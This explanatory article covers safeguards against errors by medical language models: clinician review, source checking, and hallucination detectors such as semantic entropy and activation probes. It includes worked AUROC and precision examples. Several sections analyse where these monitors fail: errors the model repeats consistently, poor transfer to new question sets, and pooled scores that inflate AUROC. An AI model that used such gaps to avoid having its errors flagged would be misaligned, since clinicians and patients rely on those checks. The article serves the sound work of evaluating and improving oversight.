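# Human oversight and external fact-checking as safeguards for medical language models

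## What goes wrong when language models are used in medicine, and what could catch it?

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Doctors use them to draft notes and letters and to look things up, and members of the public ask them about symptoms, drugs and test results. The text usually reads well even when it is wrong. Hospitals, software companies and regulators have therefore looked for ways to catch errors before they reach a patient. The main ones are software that scores how likely an answer is to be false, checks against outside medical sources, and review by a clinician.

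*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a healthy London man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. His general practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that summarises incoming documents for the patient record. Around that time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary on file left out the tonsillitis and instead described chest pain and shortness of breath, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", along with type 2 diabetes, a list of drugs with doses, and a hospital address of 456 Care Road, Health City.

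A member of staff checked this summary and spotted the mistake, but got distracted while correcting it and saved the original version by accident, according to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS). The screening invitation presumably followed from the false diabetes entry. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test the day after the patient opened the letter, so the known harm was a moment's worry and a pointless appointment. It could easily have been worse, since the next doctor might have acted on the heart diagnosis and the drug list. Another NHS worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never know about such an error.

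### Who reads the output first

Human review is most firmly built into drafting tools. Ambient scribe software listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note, which the clinician then reads and signs. Summarisers such as Annie condense letters and reports. Annie is registered in the UK as a low-risk medical device, a category in which a clinician must review the output before anyone acts on it or files it. Anima also offers automatically generated messages to patients, and an error in one would go straight to the patient if nobody read the draft.

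Clinicians may not always check what these tools write. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) reports that doctors did not have to attest that they had verified notes from the AI scribes the province had approved. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at one Romanian hospital in early 2026. The 56 who used generative AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly through ChatGPT, estimated that they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and 36 of them reported having come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. These are self-reports from a single hospital, where fewer than half of the invited staff took part. The 70% figure is more likely too high than too low, because people seldom understate their own diligence.

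Clinicians also ask models which drug to use, which test to order, or whether to refer a patient. The doctor who asked is the first to read the answer, and doctors often ask because they are unsure. That makes them less likely to catch a mistake in the answer than in a note about a consultation they have just held.

When members of the public ask a language model for health advice, normally no professional reads the answer. More than 230 million people a week bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). About a third of adults use AI for health advice, according to a poll by the health research organisation KFF cited in HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026).

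### Hallucinations and omissions

A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation about chest pain in which the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible on the recording, but the AI scribe's note records a definite aspirin allergy. The patient might really be allergic, but nothing in the recording supports it, and a doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

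An omission is a clinically relevant fact that the model leaves out. The missing tonsillitis in the London record was one.

Researchers do not agree on these terms. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts any misleading medical content as a hallucination, a wider definition than the one above. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviews 21 sources and concludes that it is hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are without a shared definition.

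Some errors are easy to spot because they make no sense in context. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a Dutch-language scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care". In the notes that Fox and colleagues audited, the skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. That error is much more dangerous because a patient with a skin complaint might well be taking cetirizine, so a reader is less likely to notice the mistake.

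### How often it happens

The most detailed count of errors in drafted notes comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments on a 2023 version of GPT-4 with different prompts and workflows, each using 25 primary-care consultations, which produced 450 notes. Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two doctors per note. They compared every sentence of the note with the transcript to find hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript with the note to find omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected.

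Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 contained hallucinations (1.47%), and 84 of those (44%) were major. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of those (16.7%) were major. The two overall rates have different denominators, so comparing them makes little sense. Counts per note are easier to interpret. On average, every five notes had about one major hallucination and about three major omissions. Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one because omissions were so much more common overall, even though, as Asgari and colleagues stress, any single hallucination was more likely to be major.

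Results also varied widely around the averages. One workflow, which first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while the best prompt produced one. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts, so they had an interest in showing that the errors could be reduced, though they published the failures as well as the successes.

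GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the newest comparable evidence on notes is an August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues, in which three commercial AI scribes produced 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and two further AI reviewers tried to refute each one that looked important. At least one error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have prevented them from inventing names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors, the figure was 24.8%. Clinicians who rechecked samples upheld 20 of 21 findings in one sitting and 12 of 12 in another.

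Most of the apparent gap between one note in three and 1.47% of sentences comes from the change in unit. Asgari's notes averaged about 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of notes would contain at least one (1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹). The true share was probably lower because real errors cluster, and Fox and colleagues also counted omissions. We therefore can't tell from these two studies whether scribes improved in between.

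The strictness of the reviewer matters even more. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction with a lenient one, using the same reviewing model and evidence, the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed error, depending on the standard. A single error rate for a scribe is therefore hard to trust unless it is reported with the rule for counting errors.

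The newest models make far fewer plain factual errors when answering questions than those of a year earlier. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on conversations about stroke care and, in October 2025, found nine hallucinated responses from OpenAI's o3, three from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two from GPT-5. In June 2026 it found none from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Fable 5, and one from Gemini 3.1 Pro. On *MedPhysBench* (2026), a November test of medical physics calculations and error detection, Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.0%.

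Open-ended clinical decisions are harder. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with cancer of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat. GPT-5.1, the best overall, scored 94.7 out of 100 for its decisions at diagnosis but 54.2 at staging, which involves working out how far the tumour has spread. No model scored above 56.0 at staging. Models typically failed at staging by making a wrong decision, whereas in the first work-up and in follow-up they more often left a decision out. Models also made serious errors in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of advice on primary-care cases that might need a specialist. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more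 than 80% of the severe errors. GPT-5.1 is a generation behind GPT-6 Astra, which *MedPhysBench* included, so these scores may be out of date.

Published error rates for advice to the public go out of date even faster. In April 2026 news outlets reported a study in *BMJ Open* that judged about half of chatbot answers to health questions problematic, and 19.6% highly so. The researchers had tested the free models of February 2025 with prompts designed to draw out misleading answers, according to The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*, so the results don't show what a patient would get now from a neutral question. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not publish the share itself, so readers cannot tell whether it fell from 10% to 3% or from 1% to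 0.3%.

Another cited figure, that 91.8% of physicians have encountered AI hallucinations, comes from the clinician survey by Kim and colleagues. Heydari and Alavi note that its respondents came mainly from regions with strong AI infrastructure. The figure measures how many doctors have ever encountered a hallucination, so a doctor who saw one bad answer in a thousand would count the same as one who saw a hundred in a thousand.

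### Three safeguards

A hallucination detector scores each answer for how likely it is to be a hallucination and flags the answer if the score passes a set threshold. Many detectors use signs of the model's own uncertainty, such as how much its answers vary when someone asks the same question several times, or patterns in its internal activity. This information isn't available to a doctor who reads the finished answer or checks it against a textbook. But such a detector has no independent information about medicine or the patient, so it can miss an error that the model makes consistently. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen correct one.

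Checking against outside sources brings in evidence that the model did not generate. Developers can do this before the model answers, by fetching passages from guidelines or journals for it to answer from (retrieval grounding), or afterwards, by splitting the answer into single claims and comparing each with a source (claim-level verification). For a clinical note, the source is the transcript or the patient's record. These checks can catch an error that the model states confidently, provided the source covers the point and is correct. Anyone who compared the London summary with the hospital's document would have noticed the angina at once. To find omissions, a checker has to start from the source and look for each point in the answer, as the doctors in Asgari's study did when they went through the transcripts.

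Human review means that a person reads the output before use and can change or reject it. The clinician knows things that may not appear in any document, such as how ill the patient looked, what a half-finished sentence meant, or whether an examination took place. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues audited wrote physical-examination findings into notes of telephone consultations, which any doctor who had made the call would know were impossible. But *From authoring to editing*, an article on training doctors to use scribes, points out that review protects patients only if it happens and the reviewer is competent at it, and that the published evidence on scribes establishes neither. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, is one reason for doubt. Patients can be the last check, as in London, though they find errors mostly by luck.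 Ynetnews reported Australian cases in which one scribe recorded the wrong breast for a patient with breast cancer and another recorded epilepsy in a patient who did not have it.

### Counting what a check catches

The same table can describe all three safeguards, whether the check is a detector, a comparison with sources or a person. In this invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong, and the check flags 170 of the 1,000.

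| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 |

The base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong before any check, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of right answers that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 80 of 170, or about 47%.

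Precision depends on both columns of the table, so it changes with the base rate even when sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which each use one column, stay the same. Suppose only 15 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, close to the rate at which Asgari and colleagues found hallucinated sentences. The same check would catch 12 of them and raise about 99 false alarms, so precision would drop to about 11%. Someone would have to read roughly nine flagged answers to find one real error.

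The table counts flagged errors, but someone still has to act on each flag. The member of staff in London noticed the false summary, so that error belongs in the top left cell with the successes, even though it still reached the patient's record.

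## How do hallucination detectors work, and what does AUROC measure?

Hallucination detectors come in three main kinds. Some calculate a score from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Others ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. A third kind uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

### Token probability and token entropy

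A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. In an example from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), "footballer" may get a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", but many continuations are about equally likely after "John Smith is a", so the model's pick there is close to a guess.

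The simplest score is −ln p, where p is the probability of the token the model picked. It is near 0 for a token that was almost certain and grows as the token becomes less likely. Token entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, uses the probabilities of all the candidate tokens. Suppose a model gives the four options of an exam question probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. If it picks the first option, −ln p is 0.03 and the entropy is 0.17. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the scores rise to 0.92 and 1.28. The highest possible entropy for four options is 1.39.

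For a longer answer, the detector uses either the model's average uncertainty across all tokens or its uncertainty about the most doubtful token. Averaging can hide a wrong dose, which may be one doubtful token in an otherwise predictable sentence. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) compared nine detectors on five models that answer questions about images from inside the gut. The two scores based on the most doubtful token had average AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.66, against about 0.60 for the two averaged scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1, so all four were only modestly better than guessing.

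Token probabilities do better on exam questions. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and also asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The ratings were nearly always above 80, whether the answers were right or wrong, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. The AUROC for the probability of the answer letter was about 0.70 for the weakest models and 0.87 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

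At the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, this check would flag 87% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 21% of its right ones. Because GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, about two thirds of the flagged answers were correct. The threshold rounded to 100%, so the check would flag even a letter with a probability of 98%.

An exam letter is an easy case because it is a single token. In free text, probability also depends on length and wording. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) found that one model gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The true sentence is longer, and each extra token multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below one. Averaging over tokens corrects for length but not for wording. If a model could state the same fact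 in five ways, each wording gets only part of the probability, so the model looks less certain than it is.

### Agreement between repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT avoids the problem by comparing whole answers. Facts well covered in a model's training data should recur each time it answers, whereas invented details should change. Manakul and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on short biographies by GPT-3. They had the model write 20 more versions of each biography, at a setting that makes its output vary, and compared every sentence of the original with all 20. In one variant, a language model judges whether each new version supports the sentence, counting 0 for yes and 1 for no, and the score is the average. A sentence that 14 of the 20 versions fail to support scores 0.7.

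Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to meanings instead of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and sort them into clusters. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. The score is then

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

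where the sum runs over the clusters and P(c) is the probability of cluster c. The full version works out P(c) from the token probabilities of the answers in the cluster. A "discrete" version simply uses the cluster's share of the answers, and it performs about as well.

One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that ten answers fell out like this (the counts are invented):

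| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, even if the model worded them differently, and ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. Across 30 combinations of model and task, including one set of life-science questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without the clustering step.

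A paragraph makes many claims, so two versions of it rarely match as a whole. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. A clinical note would need to be split and tested the same way.

The clearest medical test is *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025), which asked GPT-4o 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each, and withheld the answer when the entropy was above a threshold. At the stricter of two thresholds, accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that were still answered. Those percentages imply that the filter withheld about 262 wrong answers and 110 right ones, and let 79 wrong ones through.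 In the terms of the earlier table, it had a sensitivity of about 77% and a false-positive rate of about 30%.

### Errors that repeat

A model can give the same wrong answer consistently, so agreement among its answers doesn't show that they are correct. It may have picked up a common misconception from its training data, or may be unable to tell two structures apart in an image. If ten sampled answers all contain the same error, they land in one cluster, the entropy is 0, and the detector gives the error the same score as a well-established fact. Drawing more samples doesn't help, since they come from the same model. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They designed semantic entropy for errors that change arbitrarily from one run to the next, which they call confabulations.

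Lawal and colleagues give an example from Lingshu-32B, a medical model that answers questions about images. When shown the cecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins, the model answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples and "Cecum" in two. SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a score of 0.105, close to the bottom of its scale. The semantic entropy of an eight-to-two split is 0.50, so this wrong answer would look safer than the sotorasib answer above, where the majority was right. The error is mild, because some anatomists count the cecum as part of the colon, but a missed tumour would get the same score if the model missed it as consistently.

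For 20.4% of Lingshu-32B's hallucinated answers, at least 80% of the samples agreed with one another. Across all five models, the figure was 8.9%. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC for Lingshu-32B was 0.43, which means it tended to rate wrong answers as more reliable than right ones. Token probabilities have the same weakness when a model gives a high probability to the wrong word.

The results were worse on the radiology test's 125 questions about what was abnormal in an image. GPT-4.1 answered 12.8% of them correctly. The strict filter let through 31 of its answers, and 28 of those were wrong, so the answers that passed were slightly less accurate than the whole set.

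### Probes on internal activations

A probe can in principle catch an error that the model repeats every time, because the probe learns from examples of past errors. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. SAPLMA, a probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, takes one layer's activations at the last token of a statement, which are 4,096 numbers in the two models they used. A small neural network then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the statement is true.

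Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on true and false sentences about five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth. It classified 71% of sentences correctly with one model and 83% with the other, where guessing would give 50%. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got nearly the same figures. They objected, however, that many of the false sentences were absurd ("The zebra uses flying for locomotion"), and had difficulty applying the method to the more plausible errors that models generate.

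Many newer probes replace the neural network with logistic regression, which is simpler and seems to lose little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared the two on 12 combinations of model and question set, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. Logistic regression multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

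z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ to x_d are the activations, usually rescaled so that each has a mean of 0 and the same spread. The second line converts z to a probability: a z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88, and a z of −2 gives 0.12. Training sets the weights and the constant b so that answers already marked wrong get high probabilities and answers marked right get low ones. The weights then stay fixed, and the language model itself never changes. Some probes score a whole answer, while others, such as the one in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), score every token and so can show which words are doubtful.

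In *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), probes of this kind had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 on medical exam and research questions. A detector can also use the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the question or image contributes to the next token. *MAGIC* (Acharya, Oli and colleagues, 2026) measured how unevenly two medical models spread these weights, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Attention to the image was usually more diffuse in hallucinated answers. A logistic regression on these measurements had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.89 across three sets of questions about medical images.

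In the endoscopy comparison, ReXTrust, a trained classifier that uses activations from the middle layer, beat every other detector on all five models, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93. Semantic entropy averaged 0.49, no better than guessing. Lawal and colleagues suggest that the models' short, unvarying answers gave it little variation to measure. The comparison also favoured ReXTrust because it was trained on up to 2,400 answers per model, drawn from the same collection of images as the test and graded by the same software. The other eight detectors had no such training. In the 2024 tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy beat a simple probe, whose performance fell further when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions.

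*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches in a logistic regression whose only inputs are semantic entropy and a probe's output.

### What each kind needs and costs

| Detector | Access to the model | Labelled examples | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Token probabilities | Only to set the threshold | Almost none |
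| SelfCheckGPT, discrete semantic entropy | Text output | Only to set the threshold | Typically 10 to 20 more answers, plus comparisons |
| Probe | Internal activations | Hundreds or thousands, for each model | A small calculation |

Access to the model often determines which detector can be used. A hospital that buys a model as an online service can see its text and sometimes its token probabilities, but normally not its activations. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither provided token probabilities when the study began in 2024. Probe researchers mostly use models with publicly available weights, often small ones, so their results are weak evidence about the commercial models that most doctors and patients use.

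Detectors that rely on repeated sampling are the most expensive to run. Wienholt and colleagues report that theirs cost about $0.72 and took about six seconds per question, compared with three seconds for a single answer. Generating the 15 answers cost only $0.11. The rest went on comparing every answer with every other in both directions, which took 210 comparisons. Farquhar and colleagues need far fewer comparisons because they compare each new answer with just one member of each existing cluster. By contrast, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that SAPLMA took about a tenth of a second per answer.

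Some detectors need fewer sampled answers. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) describes a detector for questions about medical images that runs the model three times, whereas semantic entropy needs 20 or more answers. Researchers can also train a probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer, although it would presumably miss the same repeated errors that semantic entropy misses.

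### AUROC worked by hand

These detectors score answers on different scales, so a semantic entropy of 0.9 is not equivalent to a probe output of 0.9. AUROC makes the detectors comparable because it depends only on how often a detector scores a wrong answer higher than a correct one, with ties counting half.

Suppose a detector scores five answers. The two wrong ones get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three correct ones get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each correct one gives six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three correct answers' scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

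The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from another way to get the same number. Start with a threshold so high that the detector flags nothing, then lower it past one score at a time:

| Threshold | Flagged scores | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.9 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.9, 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 |
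| 0.25 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.10 | all five | 1 | 1 |

With sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, the points form a staircase. Each wrong answer that the threshold passes moves the line up by 1/2, and each correct answer moves it right by 1/3. The area underneath is made up of three columns, one for each correct answer, each 1/3 wide. Their heights are 1/2, 1 and 1, so the area is again (1/2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6.

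The area under the curve must equal the share of correctly ordered pairs. Each column under the curve represents one correct answer, and its height is the share of wrong answers that score above it, so the average height is the share of all pairs that are ordered correctly. The curve for a detector that guesses at random follows the diagonal and has an area of 0.5, while the curve for a perfect detector rises straight to the top before moving right and has an area of 1.

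Researchers like AUROC partly because they don't have to choose a threshold first. When Azaria and Mitchell tested SAPLMA on sentences that a model had written itself, its best version had an AUROC of 0.76 but classified only 64% of the sentences correctly, because a threshold of 0.5 let too many false ones pass as true. Tuning the threshold on some of the sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 71%, so accuracy at 0.5 had understated how well SAPLMA ranked them.

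AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, as long as the wrong answers and the correct answers each keep the same distribution of scores. If the five-answer example had ten copies of each correct answer, the share of wrong answers would drop from 40% to about 6%. There would be 60 pairs, 50 of them in the right order, so the AUROC would still be 5/6. Lawal and colleagues chose AUROC as their main measure because the share of hallucinated answers in their test ranged from 44% to 77% across models.

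## Why is a high AUROC not a safety guarantee?

AUROC is still the standard metric for hallucination detectors. *OpenHalDet* (2026), which compares 16 of them, uses it as the main measure. A high AUROC means a detector usually scored wrong answers above right ones on the questions its developers tested. A hospital would also need to know how many errors the detector would miss in daily use, and whether those are the dangerous ones.

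Vankadaru and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had four open models answer about 21,000 medical questions each, then trained a probe for each model to predict from its activations which answers were wrong. The probe for Llama-3.1, a general model, had the highest AUROC, 0.863. The probes for three medical models, BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, had AUROCs of 0.808, 0.796 and 0.767. All four models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, but the problems described below can affect a detector for any model. The researchers warn in their ethics statement against treating a high AUROC as a safety guarantee.

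### Choosing a threshold

Before anyone can use a detector, they have to pick a threshold, and a lower one catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Llama-3.1 got 20.8% of the questions wrong, or 208 in every 1,000. Vankadaru and colleagues report the probe's precision at four levels of sensitivity, and the other numbers follow from those:

| Sensitivity | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision |
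|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 104 | 104 | 74 | 58.3% |
| 70% | 146 | 62 | 138 | 51.3% |
| 80% | 166 | 42 | 187 | 47.1% |
| 90% | 187 | 21 | 265 | 41.4% |

At 80% sensitivity, the probe raises 187 false alarms among 792 right answers, a false-positive rate of 23.6%. If the model improves until only 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the probe's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same, the probe catches 16 errors and misses 4. It also flags about 231 of the 980 right answers. Precision drops to 6.5%, so a reader has to check about 15 flagged answers to find one error, even though the AUROC is still 0.863.

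The general formula is

precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)),

where s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate. For half of the flags to be real errors at a 2% base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 23.6% to about 1.6%.

A base rate of 2% is realistic. Llama-3.1 got only 1.8% of the questions wrong in one of the four question sets, and some newer models make even fewer plain factual errors. The assumption that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same is weaker, because they can also change with the kind of question.

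Precision can also make the worse detector look better. At 80% sensitivity, Meditron's probe had a precision of 74.7%, compared with 47.1% for Llama-3.1's, even though it flagged more of the right answers (about 34%, compared with 24%). Meditron got 55.7% of the questions wrong, so flagging every answer would have given a precision of 55.7%. The probes for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA perform best on precision, as Vankadaru and colleagues write, mostly because those two models are often wrong.

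Two detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently at a given threshold. One detector might score 60% of wrong answers above every right answer but be unable to distinguish the other 40% from right answers. Its AUROC would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A second might score 60% of right answers below every wrong answer but be unable to distinguish the other 40% from wrong answers, so its AUROC would also be 0.8. The first could catch 60% of errors without flagging any right answers, while the second would have to flag 24% of right answers to catch as many. To catch 90% of errors, the first would have to flag 75% of right answers and the second only 36%.

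No AUROC value works as a pass mark. In their endoscopy comparison, Lawal and colleagues list the detectors that reach a reference point of 0.75 (75 on their scale). They call it a heuristic, not a clinically validated threshold, and note that clinical use needs a fixed operating point. All four Berkeley probes would pass, including the PMC-LLaMA probe, which flags about 37% of right answers at 80% sensitivity. Lawal and colleagues also expect their best detector to have acceptable precision at that sensitivity. But the models they tested hallucinated in 44% to 77% of their answers, so even a poor detector would have high precision on them.

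### Moving to different questions

The Berkeley questions came from four sets. MedMCQA contains questions from medical entrance exams, and MedQA contains questions from US licensing exams. The other two are parts of PubMedQA, whose questions are about the findings of research papers. Experts labelled the answers in one part, and software generated the other, known as PubMedQA-artificial.

Vankadaru and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each set and tested it on all four. These are the averages of the AUROCs in their tables:

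| Model | One probe for all four sets | Separate probes, tested on the same set | Separate probes, tested on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| BioMistral | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Meditron | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The probes for PMC-LLaMA were no better than guessing on datasets they were not trained on. For BioMistral, a probe trained on PubMedQA-artificial had an AUROC of 0.954 on that set but 0.499 on MedMCQA and 0.474 on MedQA. Llama-3.1's probes transferred best, especially between the two exam sets. A probe trained on MedQA did better on MedMCQA (0.821) than on MedQA (0.785). But a probe trained on MedMCQA dropped from 0.859 on that set to 0.630 on the expert-labelled part of PubMedQA.

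Detectors can also fail to transfer between fields outside medicine. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of small groups of neurons in five open models, across six fields including law, finance and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same field and 0.563 when they came from different fields.

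More varied training data may help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some probes trained on a single kind of falsehood failed on others, in one case with an AUROC of about 0.28. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each. A hospital could therefore collect labelled examples of each kind of question it expects, although it still wouldn't know how the probe would handle a kind it had left out.

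A high AUROC on one model may not carry over to another either. In the Berkeley comparison, token probability had an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama-3.1 but 0.27 for PMC-LLaMA, where wrong answers tended to score as safer than right ones.

### How pooling can raise the score

The overall AUROC of 0.796 for Meditron's probes is hard to reconcile with their results on exam questions. The AUROC was 0.612 within MedMCQA and 0.582 within MedQA, yet those two sets supplied nearly three quarters of the questions.

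Differences in the base rate of wrong answers could explain much of the gap. Meditron got 71% of MedMCQA questions and 74% of MedQA questions wrong, but only 4.7% of PubMedQA-artificial questions. A probe can therefore do well on the mixture by giving high scores to exam questions and low scores to PubMedQA questions, without telling right answers from wrong ones within either group. Changing the base rate of a whole test doesn't change AUROC if the score distributions for right and wrong answers stay the same, but here the base rate differs between groups that the probe can tell apart.

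*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of reasoning models, gives a formula that separates the two effects:

AUROC (pooled) = λ × AUROC (within groups) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (between groups)

Here λ is the share of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which both come from the same question set. For Meditron, λ is only about 0.24. A score could depend only on the question set, with higher values for sets where Meditron makes more errors. Every pair within a set would then be a tie, which counts as 0.5. Between sets, the wrong answer would get the higher score in about 86% of pairs. The pooled AUROC would be 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.76 × 0.86, or about 0.77, without any information about individual answers.

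The real probe's 0.796 is only slightly higher. The separate probes' average AUROC within sets, weighted by the number of pairs, was about 0.60. Replacing 0.5 with 0.60 in the formula gives almost exactly the published figure.

The same calculation for PMC-LLaMA gives 0.76, against a published 0.767. For BioMistral it gives 0.72, against 0.808, and for Llama-3.1 it gives 0.67, against 0.863. The Llama-3.1 probe must therefore have picked up much more than the source of the question, which fits its good results within the exam sets.

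Vankadaru and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, which is an interpretation of their tables. Smaller training sets are another possible cause. The pooled probe for Meditron had 20,912 training answers, while the separate probes had between 930 and 10,177. Testing the pooled probe within each set would help show which explanation is right.

Pooling answers from different models can raise a detector's AUROC. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a detector had an AUROC of 0.924 on the pooled answers of six models, whose hallucination rates ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%, but an average of 0.896 when the AUROC was calculated for each model separately. For this reason, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses the plain average of the separate AUROCs as its main result and gives the pooled figures only for completeness. A clinic that asks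 mostly one kind of question should look at the AUROC for that kind.
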